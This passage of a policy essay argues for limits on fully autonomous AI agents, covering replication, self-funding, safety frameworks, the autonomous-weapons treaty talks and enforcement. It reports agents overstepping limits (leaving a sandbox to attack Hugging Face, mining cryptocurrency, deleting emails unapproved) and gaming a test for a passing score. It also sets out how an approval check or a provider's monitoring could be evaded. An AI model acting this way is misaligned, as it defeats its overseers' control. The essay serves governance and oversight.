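A workable rule would therefore apply just before a new version starts acting. Agents could write code and run experiments, but a new version could not replace the old one or receive any credentials until a named person had approved it based on tests the agent couldn't alter. Changing the files changes their digital fingerprint, so an inspector could compare fingerprints to check that the running model and scaffold match the approved version. Large training runs can also be detected in other ways, and the Beijing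 statement calls for governments to register those above a certain size. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its scaffold, which takes far less computing power, so a register of training runs would not have included it.

This rule wouldn't prevent a laboratory from approving new versions too hastily, and slowing progress overall would still take a limit on capability.

### Earning its own keep

Neither document mentions self-funding. The closest limit is the Beijing statement's ban on actions that "unduly increase" a system's power and influence, but "unduly" can be interpreted in many ways. A more specific rule would forbid an agent from controlling money it can spend on its own operation unless a person can freeze the account.

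Two agents that rent servers can look similar even when a firm controls only one agent's spending. A firm might let its agent spend $200 a week on servers for running tests, and some of those servers might also run the agent. The firm still owns the account, sets the limit and can close the account. If the agent instead sold its services, kept the proceeds in its own cryptocurrency wallet and used them to rent servers, it would keep running even if the firm stopped paying.

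Keeping an agent running this way isn't very expensive. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a processor that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, so one copy would have to earn roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year to run continuously.

Agents with money already exist, though people have usually supplied it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey. Its holdings later passed $1 million as speculators bought a cryptocurrency it had promoted, but Ayrey kept control of the wallet. Automaton, which Conway Research released in February 2026, gives an agent a wallet to pay for its own computing, and the agent stops when the money runs out. Its developers advertise that it can edit its own code and fund new copies, so one product is meant to have all three capabilities. There is little evidence that such agents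 can cover their costs for long, and the vending-machine agent at the Wall Street Journal lost money.

In a more worrying case, the developer had not given the agent a wallet. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers, reports that an agent in training diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside server, though its task required neither. There is no sign that the agent spent anything on itself. Alibaba noticed the activity because its firewall raised an alarm.

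Researchers know less about self-funding than about copying. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, criticises earlier experiments for giving too little weight to how an agent would pay for computing. Li and colleagues found that safety benchmarks focus on outside threats, such as malicious instructions, and neglect risks from the agent itself.

Banks and cloud companies are best placed to detect a breach, because they can ask who owns an account. But RepliBench includes tasks in which a model has to pass such identity checks, and the models tested did best at obtaining money and computing power. Anyone can inspect payments in many cryptocurrencies, but the record doesn't show whether a wallet belongs to a person or an agent.

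### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

AI companies also set limits for themselves through safety frameworks, which name capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated these frameworks in 2025, and most such measures remain voluntary.

Three leading developers have stopped using replication as a trigger. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. The 2024 version reduced this to a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware, but the 2025 versions left it out.

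Good security may be a better safeguard than a replication test, because a closed model can't copy itself without first stealing its own parameters. But Anthropic chose a bad time to stop treating self-replication as a trigger, because Claude's success rate in Palisade's experiment had risen from 6% to 81% in the previous nine months.

The frameworks now pay more attention to AI research:

| Framework | One threshold | Another threshold |
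|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | A model can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work | A model can dramatically accelerate AI progress |
| OpenAI (2025) | A model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | A model fully automates AI research, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | A model has substantially accelerated AI progress | A model could replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |

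These thresholds measure how much AI contributes or how fast progress goes, whereas the rule in the Beijing statement depends on whether people approve and assist. A laboratory could therefore cross any of the thresholds with people approving every step, or break the Beijing rule with a slow system that improved itself unattended.

When a model crosses a threshold, the company usually adds safeguards rather than stopping development. The exception is OpenAI's highest level, at which the company says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Each company also tests its own models and can rewrite its own limits. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests less dependable.

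### Naming capabilities or banning full autonomy

A prohibition on capabilities would treat many agents differently from a ban on full autonomy. The table uses the working definition of full autonomy, and any copying or spending in it is unauthorised.

| Case | Under the three prohibitions | Under a ban on full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| An agent starts extra copies on the firm's servers, and engineers can halt them all | Forbidden | Allowed |
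| The connected agent starts a copy on a rented server that nobody can halt | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An agent with no effective limits runs a factory, and nobody can switch it off | Allowed | Forbidden |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Not covered | Not covered, because OpenAI could stop them |

The prohibitions are clearer because they ban acts rather than abilities. An inspector can look for an unregistered copy, a changed fingerprint or an account with no human owner, which is easier than proving that nobody can stop an agent. A ban on the ability of a model to copy itself would require inspectors to estimate what the model could do under ideal conditions, and it would cover models that people have already downloaded and can't be made to return.

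A ban on full autonomy would cover more dangers than a list of prohibited capabilities, because a list includes only the dangers that somebody thought of. The attack on Hugging Face didn't depend on self-copying, self-improvement or self-funding, and only the Beijing statement's separate line on cyberattacks would have addressed it. A list also needs regular revision, which a ban on full autonomy wouldn't, because an agent that nobody can stop is dangerous whatever it has learned to do.

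Developers could evade either a limit on self-copying and self-improvement or a ban on full autonomy. An agent might ask a second program to copy it, or improve a "different" model that then replaces it, which is why the Beijing statement sensibly includes new systems of similar ability. If the rule requires human approval, a tired employee might approve every request. To get around a ban on full autonomy, a firm might install an off-switch and leave nobody in charge of it. Each rule therefore has to name a person who approves requests or can stop the agent, and inspectors have to test whether that person actually performs that role.

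Using both limits makes sense because the list of prohibited capabilities gives inspectors something definite to look for, and the broader ban covers cases the list leaves out. Most companies would lose very little. The hypothetical firm's agent can write 500 changes a week without copying itself onto other people's servers, choosing its own successor or paying its own bills. The limits would mainly burden laboratories that want AI to do their research, and the burden would grow the longer human approval delayed their work.

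## Learning from the campaign to ban autonomous weapons

The longest-running attempt to ban a kind of machine autonomy concerns weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Campaigners have sought a ban since 2012 and diplomats have discussed one since 2014, but they have not agreed on a treaty. Some causes of the delay would also slow a ban on fully autonomous agents, while others are specific to arms negotiations between states.

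### The campaign and the Geneva talks

Non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly the following April. In May 2014 government experts met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, two more informal meetings followed before the member states set up a formal expert group in 2016. In November 2019 the states endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles, under which the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and humans remain responsible for using them.

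Campaigners did better in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later, by 166 to 3. Neither was binding. The United States voted for both, then opposed a similar resolution in 2025.

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In July 2026, he called for a global ban on these "morally repugnant" weapons (Hale, 2026, *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*).

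Governments agreed to much less on 21 November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the CCW's 128 member states gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

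### What governments want

Russia thinks existing law is enough. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that there were no convincing arguments for new prohibitions, that autonomous weapons had "big advantages", and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Its delegate asked for several more years and more sessions each year to work out how existing law applies.

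Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. Supporters argue that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states were ready in September 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number at over 70 by August. The campaign's November count of 98, published in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, isn't quite comparable because, according to JURIST, it includes states that are merely open to negotiating.

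### What cost time

Governments argued for years about what an autonomous weapon is. In 2018 China proposed a narrow definition, covering only weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off once they had started. China could then support a ban on using such weapons without giving up weapons that an army was likely to want. The working definition of a fully autonomous agent has a similar weakness, since AI companies could endorse a ban based on it and carry on almost as before.

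The expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) had a much broader draft definition, which covered any weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening, even if a person had set the target's parameters. The group agreed on a final wording in September 2026, and the American delegate said that a shared description had "long eluded us". But in November Russia still refused to negotiate a treaty, so the definition probably wasn't the main obstacle.

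Military advantage is a better explanation. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russia, like the United States and other leading developers of AI weapons, wants fewer restrictions on building them. A drone that finds its own target can still attack when jamming cuts it off from its operator. A state that gives up such drones may face an enemy that has kept them.

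The CCW's consensus rule lets any member state block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on the last night of talks, the draft still contained a promise to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, though the instrument no longer had to be binding. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

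Consensus among so many states would be hard to reach even without a determined opponent. If each of 128 states independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only 28% of the time (0.99^128 ≈ 0.28). Japan and South Korea still value the CCW because the major military powers take part. That participation matters because a treaty doesn't bind a country that refuses to join.

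Software makes all of this harder, because an update may let a drone that needs an operator today choose targets without changing how it looks from outside. The word "can" in the draft definition partly addresses this, since a weapon counts as autonomous even when its user has left that mode off. But France and the United States both listed the review of modified weapons among the questions the experts had left open.

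### Meaningful human control

The British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Under this standard, a person must understand and determine a weapon's critical acts, above all the choice of a target and the attack on it. The standard helped because diplomats could discuss people's obligations without first agreeing on the nature of machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) treats the user's "functional understanding" of the weapon as a key component of this control. That presumably means the user must know what the weapon will do in a given place, even if they cannot explain its code.

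The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more precise by setting two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, "tracking", is that a system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. The second, "tracing", is that at least one of those people must understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to approve every act. OpenAI's test in July 2026 failed on tracking because its agents pursued a passing score in ways that defeated the company's reasons for running the test.

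The standard has lost some ground in Geneva. The Pentagon has long used "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead, and the experts' report refers to control and human judgement. The programme from the UN's disarmament office lists a September side event on the retreat from "meaningful". In a UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate denies that the experts' wording sets a new legal standard or requires constant direct control.

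Giving up constant control is sensible because people who have to approve everything soon stop paying attention. Losing the word "meaningful" could matter more, as it excludes an operator who is formally in charge but lacks the time or information to say no.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

The two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the use of the rest, helped with the dispute over definitions because calling a weapon autonomous would no longer mean banning it. For example, a ship's missile defence could fall under a broad definition and remain in service with a crew able to switch it off.

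In a working paper for the talks, the ICRC (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ICRC has also long proposed limits on where, for how long and at what scale such weapons may be used. France's delegate said that the September report confirmed the two-tier approach of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. The future of that approach is less certain now that the new mandate doesn't mention prohibitions.

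The dignity argument supports the upper tier, since it is an objection to machines killing people and not to machines shooting down missiles.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

States have banned weapons before, and two treaties from the 1990s are the usual precedents.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | CCW protocol, 1995 | Separate treaty, 1997 | No treaty yet |
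| Use before the ban | Hardly any | Worldwide | Limited but growing |
| Military value | Low | Moderate | High |
| How states agreed | By consensus | In talks that allowed voting | Consensus required |
| United States, Russia and China | All joined | None joined | US and Russia resist binding rules |

The laser protocol prohibits weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had begun to market one and the US Army was developing others, but armies had little need for them. They could keep the lasers they cared about, which measure distances and guide bombs, as long as they took all feasible precautions against blinding anyone. Armies therefore gave up little under the ban, and states agreed to it before the weapon had spread.

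Landmines were already killing and maiming thousands of people a year when states negotiated a ban. In 1996 the CCW produced only restrictions, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere. There, they needed only a two-thirds majority to adopt a text, and 122 states signed the resulting ban treaty in December 1997. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, though clearance and the end of several wars also contributed, and the numbers later rose again.

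The treaty also influenced countries outside it, because mines became embarrassing to use. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recently left the treaty despite this stigma, because they feared a Russian attack.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to act early, as states did with blinding lasers, but they are asking armies to give up something valuable. They could copy the landmine campaign and negotiate outside the CCW, as Løvold recommends. A treaty without Russia and the United States might still discourage other countries from buying or using the weapons. It probably wouldn't stop an arms race between the countries that build the most advanced ones.

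### What carries over to civilian agents

The two-tier approach would also work well for AI agents, and the EU already uses it to regulate AI. The AI Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and regulates systems it classes as high-risk. A law on agents could prohibit a few things, such as running an agent that nobody can stop, and put conditions on other powerful agents. Legislators could then define agents broadly without outlawing coding assistants.

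Drafters of a ban on fully autonomous agents shouldn't copy the words "specifically designed" from the laser protocol, because nobody designed OpenAI's agents to leave their sandbox. The protocol also requires precautions with permitted lasers, and that requirement is the more useful model. A similar rule would require a developer that runs capable agents within limits to take precautions against their escape, whatever it intended.

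Meaningful human control also carries over, and so do the limits that the ICRC wants to place on weapons:

| Limit on a weapon | Equivalent for the invented firm's agent |
|---|---|
| Kinds of target | Which files and accounts it may change |
| Area of operation | Which servers it can reach |
| Duration | How long it may run before somebody restarts it |
| Scale of use | How many changes it may deploy before somebody checks the results |
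| Situation, such as no civilians nearby | Only changes that the firm can reverse |

These limits let people keep control without approving each step. If the firm removed its approval step but made the agent pause after every 50 changes until an engineer had checked how those changes were working, about one harmful fault would go live between checks. Irreversible changes would still need to be reviewed first, but the pauses would limit how long a problem could continue.

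The lesson about acting early applies only to narrow capabilities. Millions of programmers already rely on agents that write and run code, so it is too late to stop firms from adopting them. But few businesses need agents that copy or fund themselves, so a ban on those would resemble the protocol on blinding laser weapons. It would be much easier to pass before an industry depends on such agents.

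Anyone seeking an international agreement on agents should also avoid a forum where each state has a veto. Going ahead without the major powers would weaken such an agreement more than it weakened the landmine treaty. Every country that gave up its mines removed some of the danger, whereas American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. But those companies want to sell their agents abroad, so countries that signed would have some leverage over developers in countries that didn't, because they could make compliance a condition of access to their markets.

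### What doesn't carry over

Stigma is much weaker against civilian agents. Landmine campaigners could show photographs of children who had lost their legs, but most people know agents as products that fix web pages or book flights. Even in the weapons talks, India's delegate warned against stigmatising emerging technologies. People may still be disgusted by particular acts, such as an agent sending a false murder tip to the police. Such disgust would help a campaign against specific abuses more than one against autonomy in general.

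Civilian agents also have far more makers and users than autonomous weapons do. A weapons treaty mainly restricts what governments do with their own arsenals, and landmine inspectors can count mines. A limit on agents would have to apply to thousands of companies and many individuals, some of whom could make a permitted agent much more autonomous by changing a setting.

The invented firm also has less reason to resist limits than an army, which may fear losing a war if it accepts them. The firm would give up at most about a tenth of its possible savings by keeping an engineer on watch and reviewing irreversible changes, and its competitors would face the same costs if the limit were law. AI laboratories racing to automate their own research are closer to the position of the military powers, so they are the most likely to mount the kind of opposition that has held up the weapons talks.

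The biggest difference from weapons is that civilian law already has ways to restrain AI agents. A foreign civilian can rarely sue an army over an attack in wartime, and most insurance policies exclude war. Companies don't have the same protection. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 decision in which an American court allowed a job applicant to argue that Workday, a supplier of AI screening software, had acted as the employers' agent. They also note that company directors have to keep themselves informed and maintain systems that report serious risks to the board, so directors who never asked what their company's AI agents were doing could breach those duties even if no law mentioned AI agents. Insurers can also set conditions, such as requiring a firm to demonstrate a working off-switch before they cover it.

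A parliament can require insurance or a shutdown drill by majority vote, without consensus among 128 states, and it can amend the rule the next year if the definition turns out badly. But even very good civilian rules wouldn't solve the problem of autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so an agent that a company couldn't lawfully sell to a hospital might still be available to an army.

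## Checking whether a ban could be enforced, and by whom

After a parliament bans fully autonomous agents, somebody has to find them. The hardest objection to a ban is that anyone with a capable model can remove human approval by changing one setting.

### One condition in a loop

Reduced to its essentials, a scaffold works like this:

```
while not finished:
    action = model.propose(goal, record)
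    if approval_required and not person_approves(action):
        record.add("refused")
        continue
    record.add(run(action))
```

After the model proposes an action, the third line requests a person's approval. If somebody sets `approval_required` to false, the scaffold skips this step and otherwise runs as before. Limits inside the `run` function are no safer, because whoever can edit the third line can usually edit that function too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines low autonomy as pausing for approval at frequent checkpoints. By that definition, changing this setting can move the same model from low to high autonomy, and an inspector who examined only the model would find no difference.

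People have been changing this setting since the first popular agents appeared. In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop of this kind. It asked the user to authorise each command unless the user started it in "continuous mode", which the instructions described as potentially dangerous. Within weeks somebody had used that mode to launch ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy humanity. It searched the web for nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter. Nothing came of it, mainly because agents built on GPT-4 tended to get stuck. Agents now get stuck too rarely for this to offer protection.

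The best-known successor is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent by Peter Steinberger that became popular in January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps, works with closed or open-weight models, and can wake up on a schedule to look for tasks. In February, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest emails to delete and wait for confirmation. It began deleting them without waiting, and Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. The record of the work had grown so long that the software condensed it, and the instruction to wait was lost. Because that instruction was only text for the model to read, a rule that requires approval should make the software that carries out the actions check for it, as in the third line above.

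Yue's agent wasn't fully autonomous under the working definition, because its owner could reach the machine. To escape everyone's control, an agent also needs a model that no company can switch off and a computer that nobody will unplug. Suppose the invented firm's connected agent starts copies on ten rented servers, and all ten use a closed model through one access key. The provider can stop them all by cancelling that key. Almost any agent that is fully autonomous in the strict sense will therefore run on an open-weight model, unless somebody has stolen a closed one or the provider hasn't noticed the agent.

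### What open-weight models change

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, about three on average according to a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that the leading open-weight model at the start of December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released a month earlier. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model still scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot can't take the model back from people who have downloaded it, and those people can train it on the material Moonshot removed.

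A limit on closed models alone therefore delays the spread of any given ability by months. That delay has some value, since software maintainers can use it to fix flaws before everyone can run an agent that finds them. It also means that the most capable models at any moment belong to a few companies that governments can find.

Governments could forbid companies from publishing the parameters of very capable models. This would do more to enforce a ban than any rule about scaffolds, but it would need China's cooperation, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. It would also deprive universities and small firms of models they can inspect and run privately, and leave them more dependent on a few suppliers.

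### Where a limit could take hold

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that govern its dealings with people, companies and legal institutions. These help with enforcement because an agent's owner can rewrite its scaffold but not a bank's software.

| Point of control | What a law could require | What they would see | How an owner could avoid it |
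|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Serve only agents with a named operator, and cut them off when ordered | Every request and every action the model proposes | Use an open-weight model |
| Cloud companies | Verify customers, and stop a server when ordered | The account, processor use and large transfers | Buy hardware, or rent abroad |
| Payment and identity services | Tie each account to a person who can freeze it | Who pays whom, and how much | Borrow an identity, or use cryptocurrency |
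| Firms that deploy agents | Keep written limits and records, and pass a shutdown drill | Nearly everything, if they keep the records | Install an off-switch and leave nobody in charge of it |
| Insurers | Cover only firms that have passed a drill | What the firm discloses, and later its claims | Go uninsured |

Model providers have the best view of what agents are trying to do, but they can't see the approval step, which runs on the customer's machine. If the invented firm's agent finished a change every 20 seconds at three in the morning, the provider could infer from the timing that nobody was reviewing its work. But the firm could hide this by adding a random delay and an automatic "approved". A provider can more easily enforce a rule about acts that appear in the requests themselves, such as an agent trying to copy itself onto another company's server.

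Providers can also act against a whole class of agents. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting customers use their flat-rate subscriptions for OpenClaw and similar tools, and made them pay separately for that use. It did this because of the load on its systems, not for safety. Providers usually charge by the amount of text a model processes, so they earn a lot from an agent that works all night without supervision and have little commercial reason to block it.

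Existing law can give AI providers a reason to enforce a ban. *Chilling autonomy* (Cihon, 2024) argues that policymakers can already use laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cyber crime to steer development towards agents that allow appropriate human oversight. A provider worried about those laws could forbid customers from running agents they can't stop, and close the accounts of customers who did. This could start without a new statute, but a provider could drop the rule whenever it chose, and people who have already downloaded a model can run it without accepting a company's terms.

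Cloud companies could help enforce a ban where providers can't, because the largest open-weight models are too big for most home computers. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that these companies verify the identity of foreign customers. They could also isolate agents more securely. Blycha and colleagues describe a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA that confines each agent to a sandbox and can quarantine it if it tries to leave. The quarantine is controlled from separate hardware, and an agent without access to that hardware can't edit the control. Blycha and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic from October 2026 indicating that models may be able to replicate without a data centre, and cloud companies wouldn't see those copies.

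Shops and banks can require a person's approval before a payment goes through. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of an agent that is asked to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and instead books an expensive flight to Japan. The airline could have prevented this by requiring a person's explicit consent to the purchase. That consent is harder to prove because, as Blycha and colleagues point out, today's protocols can show that an agent has technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority.

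The firms that deploy agents are the easiest to punish, since they have addresses and assets, but many don't know what their agents are doing. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* reports that only 28% of organisations can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations contain agents that management never approved. Firms would therefore have to be required to list their agents before they could be required to control them. Where several firms' agents work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would make whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for oversight along the whole chain, which would at least give inspectors a place to start.

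A policy brief from interface, a think tank, suggests classifying agents by autonomy as a basis for liability, with insurers among those helping to work out the details. An insurer could then charge more for an agent that nobody supervises. But insurers may prefer to leave the market. Verisk, whose standard contract wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers will help enforce a limit only if the law requires firms to buy cover and some insurers are willing to sell it.

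### Hobbyists and companies

None of these controls would stop a determined hobbyist with an open-weight model and a powerful computer. Whether a ban would fail as a result depends on the harm it is meant to prevent.

Suppose a million unstoppable agents are running, 99% of them for companies, and each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a serious break-in. On average, they would cause ten break-ins a year. If a ban removed every commercial agent and no others, the remaining 10,000 would cause an average of one every ten years. That would be an excellent result if each break-in cost a few million dollars. Copyright law has a similar partial effect, keeping pirated films out of cinemas without ending piracy.

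If the harm were an irreversible catastrophe, a chance of about 10% a year would be intolerable. The calculation also assumes that hobbyists' agents are no more dangerous than companies', but people who evade a ban are probably less careful than average. A government that fears a single escaped agent therefore has to control which models people can download, because it can't inspect every scaffold. Regulating companies alone can still prevent many leaks, thefts and broken services.

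### What the United States can already do

The US Commerce Department has already used an export law to shut down two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities, according to the office of Congressman Ted Lieu. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* criticizes officials for later lifting the restrictions on Anthropic without explaining why or what had changed to make the model safe, and for taking no similar action on an OpenAI model with comparable abilities. The episode shows that a government can quickly block a closed model from a company within its jurisdiction. It also shows the danger of doing so with a law written for another purpose, because outsiders can't tell which limit the company crossed.

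A bill from Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would be most useful against closed models.

State laws mostly require disclosure. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a federal draft with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both state laws count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a safety incident. Developers must report such incidents, but neither law forbids them from running a model that might cause one.

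### Three bills before Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three major proposals before it for regulating the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), her office's summary of the July version, mentions autonomy only when defining catastrophic risk. The definition covers a model that evades control, or that commits a cyberattack or certain crimes "without meaningful human oversight", if it could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage in one incident. The known damage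 from the attack on Hugging Face was far smaller. The Foundation for American Innovation praised the July version, which included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that it let developers decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat and relied on a private auditing market that would take years to set up.

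Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. That is a strong power over products, but a check at release comes too late for some of the worst risks. OpenAI didn't intend to release the research model behind most of the trouble in July, so a licence required only for release might never have applied to it.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting autonomy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But the bill would only permit such a limit, and somebody would still have to specify the level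 of oversight. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, from about a week of human work to 32 weeks. The regulator would then be applying rules to systems very different from the ones they were written for.

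Enforcing a ban would also require enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to assess models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. It suggests that, with roughly five leading laboratories to cover, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private firms. That seems manageable, but inspecting every company that runs agents would be a much larger task, and none of the three bills provides for it.

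Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in September for binding government standards, because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary. The companies may work against such standards. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

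### Two lawsuits in California

Courts can act without waiting for Congress. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, accuses the company of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety, according to Blycha and colleagues' summary. The second claim could have wide effects because it would let a state enforce a company's published promises about oversight. If California wins, the suit will probably lead to penalties and better safeguards at one company, not a general limit on autonomy.

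Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had asked a San Francisco court for a much broader restriction. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want to block further development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. A halt would limit how capable models become, but the companies could still let their existing models act without human approval.

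As private plaintiffs under that law, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property, which the state's lawyers generally don't have to do. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time it spent responding to the practice. Even if the nonprofits show such a loss, a judge would have to decide that building a technology is itself an unfair practice. An order against five American companies also wouldn't bind Moonshot.

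### European powers over general-purpose models

The EU has the broadest powers already in law. Its AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with additional duties for those that pose systemic risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about such a model, evaluate it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission may consider a model's level of autonomy, among other criteria, when deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

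The Act doesn't set a maximum level of autonomy, though. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and a code of practice explains how. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Commission is the sole enforcer of these rules, but that the code and the Commission's guidelines aren't binding. The duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, so it's unclear whether they would cover a test of an unreleased research model in America.

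Enforcement gets harder once a model becomes an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues show that responsibility is divided between the EU's AI Office, which acts for the Commission, and national market surveillance authorities, and that this division could delay a response. They also doubt that governments have enough technical staff to enforce the rules, and argue that occasional checks are poorly suited to systems that keep acting between them.

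### International promises

The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

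Britain's proposed Manchester Compact addresses autonomy more directly. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office says that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use. "Humans must always keep control" is so far only a principle, but it could become a real limit if the compact specified who must be able to stop which systems, and how often they must prove it. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that a parliamentary committee has asked for a single independent AI oversight body with statutory powers, which would give Britain a way to enforce such a principle.

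António Guterres's one-year appeal calls for independent oversight of AI but doesn't specify any limit on autonomy.

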